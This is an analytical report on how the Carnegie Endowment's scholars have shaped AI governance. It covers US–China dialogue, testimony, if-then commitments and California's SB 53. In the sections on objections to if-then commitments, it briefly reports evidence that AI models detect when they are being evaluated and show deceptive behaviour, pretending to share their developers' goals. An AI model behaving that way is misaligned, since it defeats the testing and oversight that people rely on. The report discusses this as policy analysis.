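# The Carnegie Endowment's influence on AI governance debates and policymakers

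## What Carnegie does on AI and how its influence can be judged

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank, a research institute that writes for people in power but has no authority to make policy. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910. Its scholars work on nuclear weapons, Russia, the Middle East, climate, democracy and, in recent years, AI governance, meaning the laws, company rules and international arrangements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Officials read this work and sometimes quote it, but it is harder to show that an official acted differently because of it.

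The Carnegie Endowment has offices in Washington and California and centers in Beirut, Berlin, Brussels, New Delhi and East Asia, and says on its website that it has over 200 experts. Dan Baer, a Carnegie senior vice president, put the number of researchers at nearly 300 in *Mission over Model* (2026), an essay on what AI might do to think tanks. In an older profile for job applicants, from around its centenary, Carnegie described a staff of more than 150 in more than twenty countries.

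Carnegie takes no institutional positions, and a notice beneath its articles says so. A government therefore cannot adopt a Carnegie position on AI, only proposals by particular scholars, who are free to disagree with each other. Any credit for a proposal belongs first to the person who made it.

### The programs that work on AI

Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, under Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson, covers AI alongside cybersecurity, biotechnology and the information environment. On the program's web page, *Technology and International Affairs*, the staff call themselves "scholars and policy entrepreneurs who study and shape the global technology agenda", so influence is one of their stated aims.

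Carnegie publishes some of its AI work very quickly. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Three days later, Carnegie published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), in which Anton Leicht named three conditions for a slowdown. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a slower pace; they would need a way to check compliance, such as outside evaluators working inside the labs; and the government would have to remove legal barriers and bind any company that did not cooperate. Scott Singer added that the science of verifying such promises is still young.

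The Asia Program examined Chinese views of the same controversy. Its scholars interpret Chinese-language sources for readers who cannot read them. On November 19, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) argued in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that much of China's technical and policy community had met the idea with skepticism rather than rejection. China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering", and some American commentators had concluded that China was refusing any cooperation on safety. Singer had written in September that Beijing had rejected a slowdown, though he expected that its position might change. The November article has better evidence because Sheehan and Zhuang looked beyond the ministry to trade media and conversations with Chinese policy people.

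Carnegie California's work includes opinion research. For its *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), published on October 9, the polling firm YouGov questioned 1,601 adults in the state, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Sixty-nine percent said they would support policies to protect workers whose jobs AI displaces. Respondents also wanted the government to require safety tests for the most advanced AI models and detailed plans from companies for preventing harm.

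The Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program's work on AI is mostly about repression and resistance to it. *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, by Steve Feldstein and Shreya Joshi (September 22, 2026), introduced ten essays by members of the Digital Democracy Network, a group of thinkers and activists that Carnegie launched in 2021. It reported that 91 countries scored above the mean level of digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021, and named the spread of AI as a big factor. The Africa Program also writes on AI. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (November 2026), Jane Munga argued that Washington is focused on frontier AI and is missing a second race over whose models developers use.

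### The China AI Initiative

Sheehan, a senior fellow in the Asia Program, and Singer, a fellow in the technology program, jointly direct a project that spans both programs. The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page lists the project's three aims: to publish analysis of China's AI sector, including robotics, regulation and competition with the United States; to bring together people from the United States, China and elsewhere to discuss shared problems; and to expand the community of analysts who study Chinese AI.

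Both directors also give advice. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published on May 13, the day before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, argued for a narrow official dialogue on extreme risks. The first such talks, in Geneva in 2024, had gone badly. By Singer's account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss catastrophic risk, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted relief from export controls on chips. He thought 2026 was a better moment because Chinese laboratories had begun testing their own models for extreme risks. He proposed starting with how to run those tests, and he ruled out trading chips for safety promises.

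After the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue. In July, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposed that the dialogue aim for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange some testing methods and information about emerging threats. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan conceded that this approach might not be enough.

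He also saw a role in the less sensitive exchanges for Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. The participants can speak more freely than diplomats, and many can report back to officials they know at home. One such meeting, held in Thailand in May 2024 at about the same time as the Geneva talks, drew experts with close government ties on both sides, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Singer convenes dialogues of this kind between American and Chinese AI experts. Baer, who attended several Track 2 events over two years, wrote that the two sides' conversations used to feel entirely separate and now overlap in places. This is a participant's impression, and he did not claim to know the effect on either government.

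### How a think tank reaches policy

Dialogue abroad is only one way a think tank can influence policy. At home, its scholars can testify before a legislature, brief officials in private, write work that officials cite, draft text for them, supply them with staff, or change the terms of the debate.

Carnegie's influence is easiest to trace through testimony and citations, because committees publish who appeared before them and what they said, and anyone can find a footnote in a government report. But these records don't show all the work behind them. Carnegie's junior fellows, recent graduates who assist a senior scholar for about a year, contribute to congressional testimony and organize briefings, according to the *Carnegie Bulletin FAQ* for applicants.

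A scholar's part in drafting a policy document can be traced only if the document lists its authors, as the California Report on Frontier AI Policy did in June 2025. If a legislative aide pastes a paragraph from a scholar's email into a bill, the bill won't show where it came from.

Anyone can look up staff moves between Carnegie and government, but employment records don't show which ideas a person carried from one job to the next. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) counted more than 200 alumni of its junior fellowship, some of them in public service. Former officials also join Carnegie. Alejandro Mayorkas, the former Secretary of Homeland Security, is a visiting scholar in the technology program, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) chose Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, as its president from September.

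Private briefings are the hardest activity to observe, and they may matter most. In the Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), its then president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, wrote that Middle East scholars had briefed "scores of diplomats" and that Asia scholars had continued "back-channel dialogues" among American and Chinese AI experts. An outsider cannot tell from this who attended or what they did afterward. The report also includes a private compliment from an unnamed senior United Nations official about a Carnegie article on Iran's nuclear program. This is good evidence that the official read the article, but not that it influenced any decision.

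Carnegie may also influence how policymakers frame AI issues. According to a review of the book *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that think tanks often cannot influence the final choice but can do much to set the limits of respectable debate. If he is right, looking only at final decisions will miss some of what Carnegie's scholars achieve. A distinctive phrase makes a frame easier to trace, but most frames are not so distinctive. If American officials started to talk about "AI safety in parallel", for example, Sheehan's July 2026 article would be the obvious place to look for the phrase's origin.

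### Why credit is hard to assign

Many people have promoted the idea that the United States is in an AI race with China, which is probably the most consequential frame in American AI policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, were soon promoting the idea of a historic contest in a sponsored magazine article. With so many promoters, the idea might have been just as influential without any one of them.

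The influence of Track 2 talks is also hard to attribute to a single host. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, said at an event that the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened a US–China dialogue since October 2019 (Brookings, 2025). Carnegie's China center worked with the same Tsinghua center on dialogues and other meetings in 2024. If a Chinese expert who took part in both series later gave Beijing better advice on AI risk, it would be hard to tell which host's talks had contributed.

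The order of events is also a poor guide to influence. On May 13, Singer called for an official dialogue, and within weeks the two governments had agreed to one. But his article opens by noting that AI was already on the summit's agenda, and it praises the administration for putting it there, so he was supporting a decision that was at least partly made. Officials have good reason to welcome and cite such support, so a citation can result from a policy rather than lead to it. Influence is even harder to claim for the Carnegie California survey. Respondents favored safety testing and published plans, and California has a law on frontier AI transparency, but the governor signed that law in late September 2025 and the survey came out in October. Advisers from state government had commented on the survey's design the previous winter, but they could not have known the answers then.

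Good research can also be wasted if it arrives too late. In *Policy Influence*, Andrew Rich (2009) retells a 1971 story about Paul Weyrich, a Republican senator's aide who later helped found the Heritage Foundation. The American Enterprise Institute sent Weyrich a careful brief on the supersonic transport program, but it reached him days after the Senate had voted. A tally of publications would count that brief the same as one that arrived on time.

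In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, the political scientist Donald Abelson objects to such tallies. Institutes count media mentions, downloads and invitations to testify, which are outputs, or things that the institute and its scholars do. An institute can produce many outputs without affecting outcomes, the decisions that policymakers make. Abelson also writes that directors generally describe their influence differently depending on who is listening. The head of a Canadian think tank told him privately that "measuring our impact on public policy is virtually impossible", while directors of several American institutes claim enormous influence when donors are listening. The Canadian interview is the only specific one he cites.

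Abelson has worked on the problem for decades. The Mulroney Institute lists the 2018 third edition of his book *Do Think Tanks Matter?* and a 2021 handbook on think tanks that he edited with Christopher Rastrick. According to his university's Western News, an earlier edition of the book concluded that think tanks have less influence than their media visibility suggests. The book's reviewer in Canadian Book Review Annual identified another difficulty, that people judge an institute by whether they share its politics.

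The incentive to claim credit is easy to see in AI policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a smaller research group, reported in its *2025 Year in Review* that its recommendations were "reflected in" the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and that two bills on chip exports incorporated its research. Both claims may well be true, but a plan's drafters can reach the same position without a group's recommendation. Carnegie also claims credit. When Cuéllar announced his departure in January 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) credited his tenure with "significant policy impact", but the task force, new programs, new offices and expertise on AI that it listed are all outputs in Abelson's terms.

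### A four-step scale

Uptake, the visible use of a scholar's work by others, is different from counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. The first three steps below are degrees of uptake, and only the fourth is influence in the full sense. The examples all concern one imaginary paper, which proposes that AI companies report serious accidents to the government within 72 hours.

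1. Mentioned. An official or legislator names the work or its author. Invented example: a senator remarks in a speech that she has read the paper.
2. Cited as evidence. Someone in government relies on the work to support a factual claim or an argument. Invented example: a committee report states that companies disclose few accidents, and a footnote gives the paper's figures.
3. Adopted with credit. A recommendation turns up in a law, rule or official plan, and the people responsible say where they got it. Invented example: a bill sets a 72-hour deadline, and its sponsor's memo names the paper as the source.
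4. Shown to have changed the outcome. Evidence makes it likely that the decision would have been different without the work. Invented example: every draft of the bill had a 30-day deadline until the week the sponsor's staff met the author, no other adviser had asked for less, and the staff later testify that they would have kept the 30 days.

Reaching the fourth step requires process tracing, which means following an idea through dated documents and checking at each point whether something else would explain the change equally well. In the invented case, an accident in the news that same week might be a rival explanation. Drafts and internal emails are the best evidence, but governments seldom release them.

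The scale grades evidence of influence, so it can overstate or understate the influence itself. A paper may be cited fifty times without changing anything, while a single conversation in a minister's office may change a law but leave too little evidence to reach even the first step of the scale.

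## Congressional testimony and the use of Matt Sheehan's China research

Thirteen web searches for congressional testimony on AI by Carnegie scholars found only one case, from May 2020. The searches did not include congressional committees' own databases, so there may well be others. Staff biographies don't settle the matter, because Carnegie's *Steve Feldstein* page lists no testimony even though Feldstein is the one scholar who certainly gave some. The *Jon Bateman* and *Scott Singer* pages also list none.

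Feldstein spoke to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, not to a committee of Congress. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how economic relations with China affect national security. The commission holds hearings and recommends laws in an annual report, but its members are not legislators and cannot introduce bills.

### Feldstein on surveillance in Africa

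The commission's agenda for *China's Strategic Aims in Africa* (2020) lists Feldstein as a nonresident fellow at Carnegie. He was also a professor at Boise State University. His subject was Chinese surveillance technology, especially "safe cities", Huawei's name for networks of cameras and tracking devices that serve the police. Huawei says it installed 1,800 high-definition cameras in Nairobi and linked them to a national police command center.

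Feldstein had published a global index of AI surveillance the year before, and he updated its African data for the hearing. In *China's Strategic Aims in Africa*, Feldstein (2020) counted thirteen African countries with advanced surveillance systems. Chinese firms supplied twelve of them, and nine were building safe cities.

He told a commission that studies threats from China that safe cities were "most likely" not a major tool of repression in Africa "at present." Most governments lacked the staff and money to use them well, and preferred to shut down the internet or arrest journalists. Chinese firms were also not the only suppliers of surveillance technology, since Israeli, Italian and German companies had sold spyware to Ethiopia. He found the evidence inconclusive on the popular fear that China was using safe city systems to collect Africans' data.

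He recommended that Congress set up a high-level panel to propose norms for the responsible use of surveillance technology, create a separate fund for digital rights groups, and pay for digital infrastructure through the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, so that African governments would have an alternative to Chinese suppliers. The third recommendation follows from his research, because his contacts had told him that Chinese firms won contracts by offering low prices and being willing to go where Western firms did not.

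The commission's 2020 annual report says that its section on Africa draws on the May hearing, along with staff and contracted research. That acknowledgment alone does not show that Feldstein's caution influenced the section, which could have drawn on the hearing without using his testimony.

### Whom the committees call

Congress has held many hearings on China and AI since then, with witnesses from other institutions. At an April 2025 hearing prompted by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the House Science Committee heard from the R Street Institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), New York University and the Institute for Progress. The witnesses at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, on December 2, 2025, included Gregory Allen of CSIS, who had also testified in April, and Tarun Chhabra, head of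 national security at Anthropic.

The pattern continued in 2026. In January, Jon Finer testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee as a former deputy national security adviser (*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026). On April 16, the witnesses before the House Select Committee on the CCP came from the Silverado Policy Accelerator, the America First Policy Institute and Brookings (*China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, 2026). In June, David Feith testified before the Senate Banking Committee for the Hudson Institute (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026).

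Five hearings are a small sample, and they don't show why Carnegie was missing from the witness lists. The parties may choose witnesses who can help them in an existing dispute, which in these years was largely about whether to sell advanced chips to China. Feith explained why export controls were important, while Kyle Chan of Brookings said they were only a partial solution. A specialist in how Beijing regulates its own companies has less to offer either side.

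Chan's written testimony in April included a chart by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of Carnegie, although Sheehan did not attend the hearing.

### Sheehan's account of how China makes AI rules

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan examined three early Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the official term for deepfakes and similar media) and generative AI. He described the process behind such rules as a funnel with four layers, rather than as orders straight from Xi Jinping.

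The first layer is the real world, including new products, scandals and economic worries. The second is Xi and the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party, which determine which problems matter and which solutions are unacceptable. The third is what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", where professors, think tank analysts, journalists and companies argue over what a rule should do. In the fourth, party and state agencies write the text of the rules and compete to control it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has been the most important of these agencies for AI. Ideas can skip a layer or return to an earlier one.

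The rule on recommendation algorithms illustrates the funnel well because it began with one controversy and a second shaped it along the way. Sheehan returned to the rule's origins in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024).

The issue began with Toutiao, a ByteDance news app whose software chose stories for each reader based on what that reader had clicked on before. Readers liked this, but it alarmed the Chinese Communist Party, which expects to set the day's headlines. In 2017 the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, ran a series of commentaries attacking the practice. The party's concern at this point was control of information, and a rule written then would probably have covered little else.

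In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food-delivery drivers, who were running red lights because the apps' algorithms kept shortening the time allowed for each trip. The article caused a public outcry. People were also complaining that shopping and travel apps charged loyal customers more than new ones.

The internet regulator published a draft in August 2021, and the final rule, which took effect on March 1, 2022, reflected all of these complaints. Platforms must promote party-approved values and register any algorithm that could sway public opinion. They must also let users turn off personalized recommendations, and they may not use algorithms to charge unreasonably different prices. Companies that dispatch workers by algorithm must protect those workers' pay, hours and rest.

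Sheehan explains how a rule that began as censorship also became labor law, with a clause on drivers. His method resembles process tracing, working backward from the finished text. As is usual when this method is applied to a closed system, the public debate leaves a record but the bargaining inside the agencies mostly does not, so the third layer may look more important than it was.

### What Americans should learn from the rules

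By July 2026 Sheehan was drawing lessons for the United States. He wrote that China had built the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations in four years, with mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. The early rules controlled online information. Later ones covered companion chatbots and labels for AI-generated content, and safeguards for AI agents were on the way. He thought Washington could learn from China's regulatory tools, such as technical standards that experts from companies, universities and government write together, but he did not want it to copy a system that conflicts with American ideas of free speech.

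By contrast, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules look strict but are lenient in practice. In her view, they give the public little protection and serve mainly to signal to companies and investors that the state wants the industry to grow. She warned that this leniency could allow serious accidents.

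The two scholars agree that the rules did not stop Chinese AI companies from growing, but they differ over what that proves. If Sheehan is right, the United States could require registration and testing with only a modest burden on companies. If Zhang is right, the burden was modest because Beijing did not ask for much, and a stricter American law might impose a heavier one. The growth of Chinese companies after 2022 is consistent with both views. Deciding between them would require knowing how often regulators refused or delayed a model, and what developers changed to get approval.

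### Is Beijing worried about AI safety?

Sheehan's other contested claim is about what China's leaders and experts fear. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) reported that AI safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied to geopolitical competition and the drive for better technology. A month earlier, the party's Central Committee had called for an AI safety oversight system in a major reform plan. But the Chinese word in that plan, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so readers can take the sentence to be about AI systems escaping human control or about dissent, depending on which they expect Beijing to worry about.

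The dispute returned in sharper form over Amodei's September 2026 essay. Sheehan and Zhuang read the Chinese reaction as something short of a rejection. They had a useful comparison from June and July, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had all said that safety might require a slower pace. The Chinese press gave those statements some coverage, and the government did not respond. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to tighten export controls on chips and preserve the American lead over the Chinese Communist Party. Official media attacked the essay within days, mostly for the part about China.

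This is decent evidence that the insult mattered more than the idea, but it isn't conclusive. Amodei's essay was also a more detailed plan, and silence in July did not mean support. The more hopeful claim, that some influential Chinese policy experts are interested in a slowdown, rests on private conversations with people whom Sheehan and Zhuang do not name. Others cannot check it, though a specialist with contacts in Beijing is well placed to hear such things.

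### The talent study and who cites it

Sheehan's work on talent is easier to cite because it is quantitative. Before Carnegie, he led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, which tracked where leading AI researchers came from and where they worked. In a December 2025 paper, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, he and Zhuang followed up on some of the same researchers. They looked up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American universities or companies in 2019 and found that 87 were still doing research at American institutions.

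That figure is high after six years of worsening relations between the two countries, but it covers a group who had already settled in the United States by 2019. It does not measure whether younger researchers still want to come, or whether students who finished their degrees in 2024 went home.

Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, used Sheehan and Zhuang's data for a different purpose. The hearing was about theft, particularly distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. American companies had accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Chan agreed that it was serious and should stop, but he said it could not fully explain how good Chinese models had become. He cited Chinese laboratories' published research as evidence that they also made real innovations, and reproduced Sheehan and Zhuang's chart of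 Chinese researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where their share reached as much as half in 2022.

The chart is weaker evidence than it appears for Chan's claim, which was about laboratories in China. The study was done because many of the best Chinese researchers work in the United States, and it counts a Chinese scientist at Google toward China's share of the talent even though that scientist does not help DeepSeek. Chan's other evidence, technical papers from the Chinese laboratories, supports his claim better. He cited DeepSeek's method for cutting the computation a model needs to process long texts, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, had adopted.

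In the same testimony, Chan also linked to a November 2025 Carnegie article on robotics when he told the committee that "embodied AI" was a priority for Chinese policymakers. So Chan, a Brookings scholar, used Carnegie's work twice, once for data and once for background. On the four-step scale this falls a little short of a citation by government, because he was a witness, not an official. His testimony put the work in front of members of Congress, but it does not show whether any of them used it.

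According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* page, the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018, has cited his research. The page does not specify which research was cited or for what purpose. The commission published its final report in March 2021, before Sheehan had written his Carnegie papers on Chinese regulation, so it was probably using work he did at MacroPolo before Carnegie hired him. If so, the credit for the citation belongs to Sheehan rather than Carnegie.

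Citations of Carnegie's work in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, should carry less weight for a different reason. Singer helped write the second edition, so a citation there could be fully deserved but would not be independent evidence that the work was useful. His role in writing the report is better evidence of influence than any citation in it would be.

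### Advice for two summits

In 2026 Sheehan and Singer moved from explaining China to advising on policy toward it. Two meetings between President Trump and President Xi, in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, soon tested that advice.

Singer set specific limits on the talks on testing that he had called for in May. In his view, the two sides could compare how they organize "red teams", the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. But they should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive information, or share specialist biological data. He also wanted the American government to prepare with the companies that build the models, because they know the models best, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests.

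Sheehan also proposed such exchanges in July as part of "AI safety in parallel". One difficulty is that a method for detecting a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. He suggested weighing the two effects. In his view, if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should want even an adversary to have it.

He also answered the objection that China might lie. He argued that the talks would not depend on trust, because experts who question each other for long enough can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. An official who merely says that his government takes bioweapons "very seriously" will not be able to answer many follow-up questions. This seems right, but, as Sheehan acknowledged, the Chinese experts' understanding of the danger would not guarantee that their government acted on it.

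Very little of this had happened by the end of September. Jeffrey Prescott (2026) harshly criticized the Washington summit in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, also for Carnegie. The administration had announced an AI dialogue and a hotline beforehand, but the meeting produced no further details. The hotline might amount to an understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier would answer each other's calls. Prescott also quoted a WIRED report that China had been "noncommittal" about anything more formal. The heads of the AI companies, whom Singer had wanted to help prepare the talks, came to the White House for the state dinner.

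Prescott openly criticizes the administration, but Trump's statements support much of what Prescott wrote. On September 22 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that concern about AI safety was a hoax and that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". After meeting Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

Trump's remark about China is poor evidence of what Xi thinks, but his remarks about his own policy show a weakness in Sheehan's proposal. "Safety in parallel" works only if each government wants to reduce the risks anyway. In September, Trump said publicly that he did not want to act, though most American doubts about such talks concern China's sincerity.

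The dialogue was agreed before July, but its content was still open, and the results Prescott reported included neither the testing exchanges nor the sharing of information about threats. The phrase "in parallel" has had some uptake. Prescott wrote that an understanding between the two countries, "even in parallel", could reduce the risk, and linked to Sheehan's article, though he was writing on Carnegie's own site.

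## Two ideas followed into policy: if-then commitments and California's frontier AI law

Carnegie's scholars have also worked on rules for the companies that build frontier AI. This work is easier to trace than advice to diplomats because company policies, bills and committee analyses are public and dated. Holden Karnofsky explained one kind of rule in his September 2024 Carnegie paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. An if-then commitment is a promise to have stated protections in place if an AI model has a stated dangerous capability, and to delay if they are not.

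### How an if-then commitment works

The "if" half is a tripwire capability, which triggers the protections. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagined a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. The model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

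The developer then needs a test. Ideally, it would compare novices trying to make the weapon with the model's help to novices trying without it, but nobody can run that experiment. A developer could instead have novices attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or more cheaply ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the questions is probably far from the tripwire. Most tests in 2024 relied on such questions.

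If the model does have the capability, the "then" half applies. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps a determined person from getting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as it neared the tripwire.

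Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about AI could still agree on if-then commitments. Someone who expects a given AI capability soon gets protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing.

In December he followed up with *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024). He looked for capabilities with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe that costs more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of one that costs more than $100 billion. His six candidates were the ability to:

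- guide a nonexpert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- help a state with moderate resources build far more destructive weapons of the same types
- make professional persuasion much cheaper, for example by changing many more votes per dollar
- greatly strengthen the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- find or exploit valuable new software vulnerabilities much faster
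- automate AI research itself, or speed it up dramatically

He offered the list as a starting point for experts to correct, and said companies had so far set the tripwires in their policies without explaining how they chose them.

### Where the idea came from

If-then commitments predate Karnofsky's work at Carnegie. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define and promote company policies of this type. Anthropic announced the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind had a framework by mid-2024. The phrase "if-then commitments" comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, as Karnofsky acknowledged.

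Around the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Every part of the idea was thus public months before the Carnegie paper, so the paper cannot have caused the company policies or the Seoul promises. Karnofsky wrote it to explain the framework to people who did not know it. He may deserve much credit for the earlier policies, but by his own account he had worked mostly through private discussions, which are hard for outsiders to assess.

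### Three objections

One objection is that nobody can measure the thresholds well. Simple tests are reassuring only while models fail them. Once a model answers expert questions correctly, the developer has to find out whether it could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Testers may also fail to find everything a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described evidence of a newer problem, which is that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them.

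Karnofsky had two replies. A developer can leave a safety margin and act when tests suggest a capability is close. Anthropic's early policy, for instance, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing power and aimed for a sixfold margin. Developers can also prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could actually run, such as having a model lead an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model passes, the developer should assume it may well have the capability. This rule is sensible, but it depends on someone paying for the hard tests before they are needed.

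Companies can also rewrite voluntary promises. Karnofsky agreed that such promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation in the long run. He even suggested that early commitments include an escape clause a company could use if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Such a clause is weak because the company under pressure decides when to use it. In 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise that it would pause regardless of what its competitors did.

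Some critics go further and argue that the warning signs have already appeared. If-then commitments written in 2020 would probably have listed deceptive behavior, or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, as a reason to stop. Bommasani and colleagues described growing evidence of such behavior in 2025, though they considered its effects benign so far, and the companies continued developing their models.

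A defender can answer that an if-then commitment requires delay only when the protections are missing. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That is roughly how a commitment on weapons advice is supposed to work, and it involved no pause. This defense is much weaker for deception. Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that the science of detecting and controlling such behavior was young, so companies had no proven protection to install. An if-then commitment would then seem to require delay.

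### From a veto to a law

California turned part of this framework into law after a first attempt failed. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have created a state board for frontier models, made developers hire outside auditors and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, complaining that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and was not based on evidence about where AI was heading. His veto message appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the next bill.

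He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, to lead a working group that would supply the evidence. Scott Singer of Carnegie and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford were the lead writers. Jonathan Zittrain, who has posts at Carnegie and Harvard, was a senior adviser, and Ian Klaus, the director of Carnegie California, was in the writing and editing group. Of the 23 people named, four were affiliated with Carnegie, fourteen with Stanford, and five with Berkeley. All took part as individual scholars, not as representatives of their institutions.

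The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final report on June 17. In the final version, it added new evidence of risk, strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power, and discussed whistleblowers who are not employees. It took no position on any bill.

Wiener was already working on a bill, SB 53. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, he said in February that he was "closely monitoring" the group's work. The Senate passed the bill on May 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), between the group's draft and final reports. The Assembly passed an amended version on September 12, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

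SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mostly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The table compares the working group's advice with the signed law.

| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose data sources, safety and security practices, testing and downstream impact | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but need not disclose data sources or downstream impact | Adopted in part |
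| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law; weigh the costs and benefits of covering contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks, including when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law; leaves out contractors | SB 1047 already had protections; new law follows the advice on subject matter |
| Incident reporting | Require reports from developers, invite them from users, and start with a narrow definition | Developers report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Adopted |
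| Third-party assessment | Encourage independent evaluation and protect outside researchers from legal threats | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no compulsory audits and no protection for researchers | Mostly omitted |
| Thresholds | Avoid generic measures of company size, do not rely on computing power alone, and keep thresholds easy to update | Most duties require both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million; yearly review | Review adopted, advice on size rejected |

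### What legislators copied and what they cut

The law's wording is the clearest evidence of the report's use. AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings, several of which repeat the report's principles almost word for word. One principle named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments" of transparency. Legislators kept that sentence but removed third-party evaluations.

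An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, in line with the working group's emphasis on outside evaluation. Amendments in early September deleted the audits, dropped contractors from the whistleblower section and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said these changes addressed opponents' concerns.

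The section on thresholds contains a less obvious match. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering how early a developer can know that the law applies, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had listed the same considerations in the same order, as "determination time", "measurability" and "external verifiability", so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

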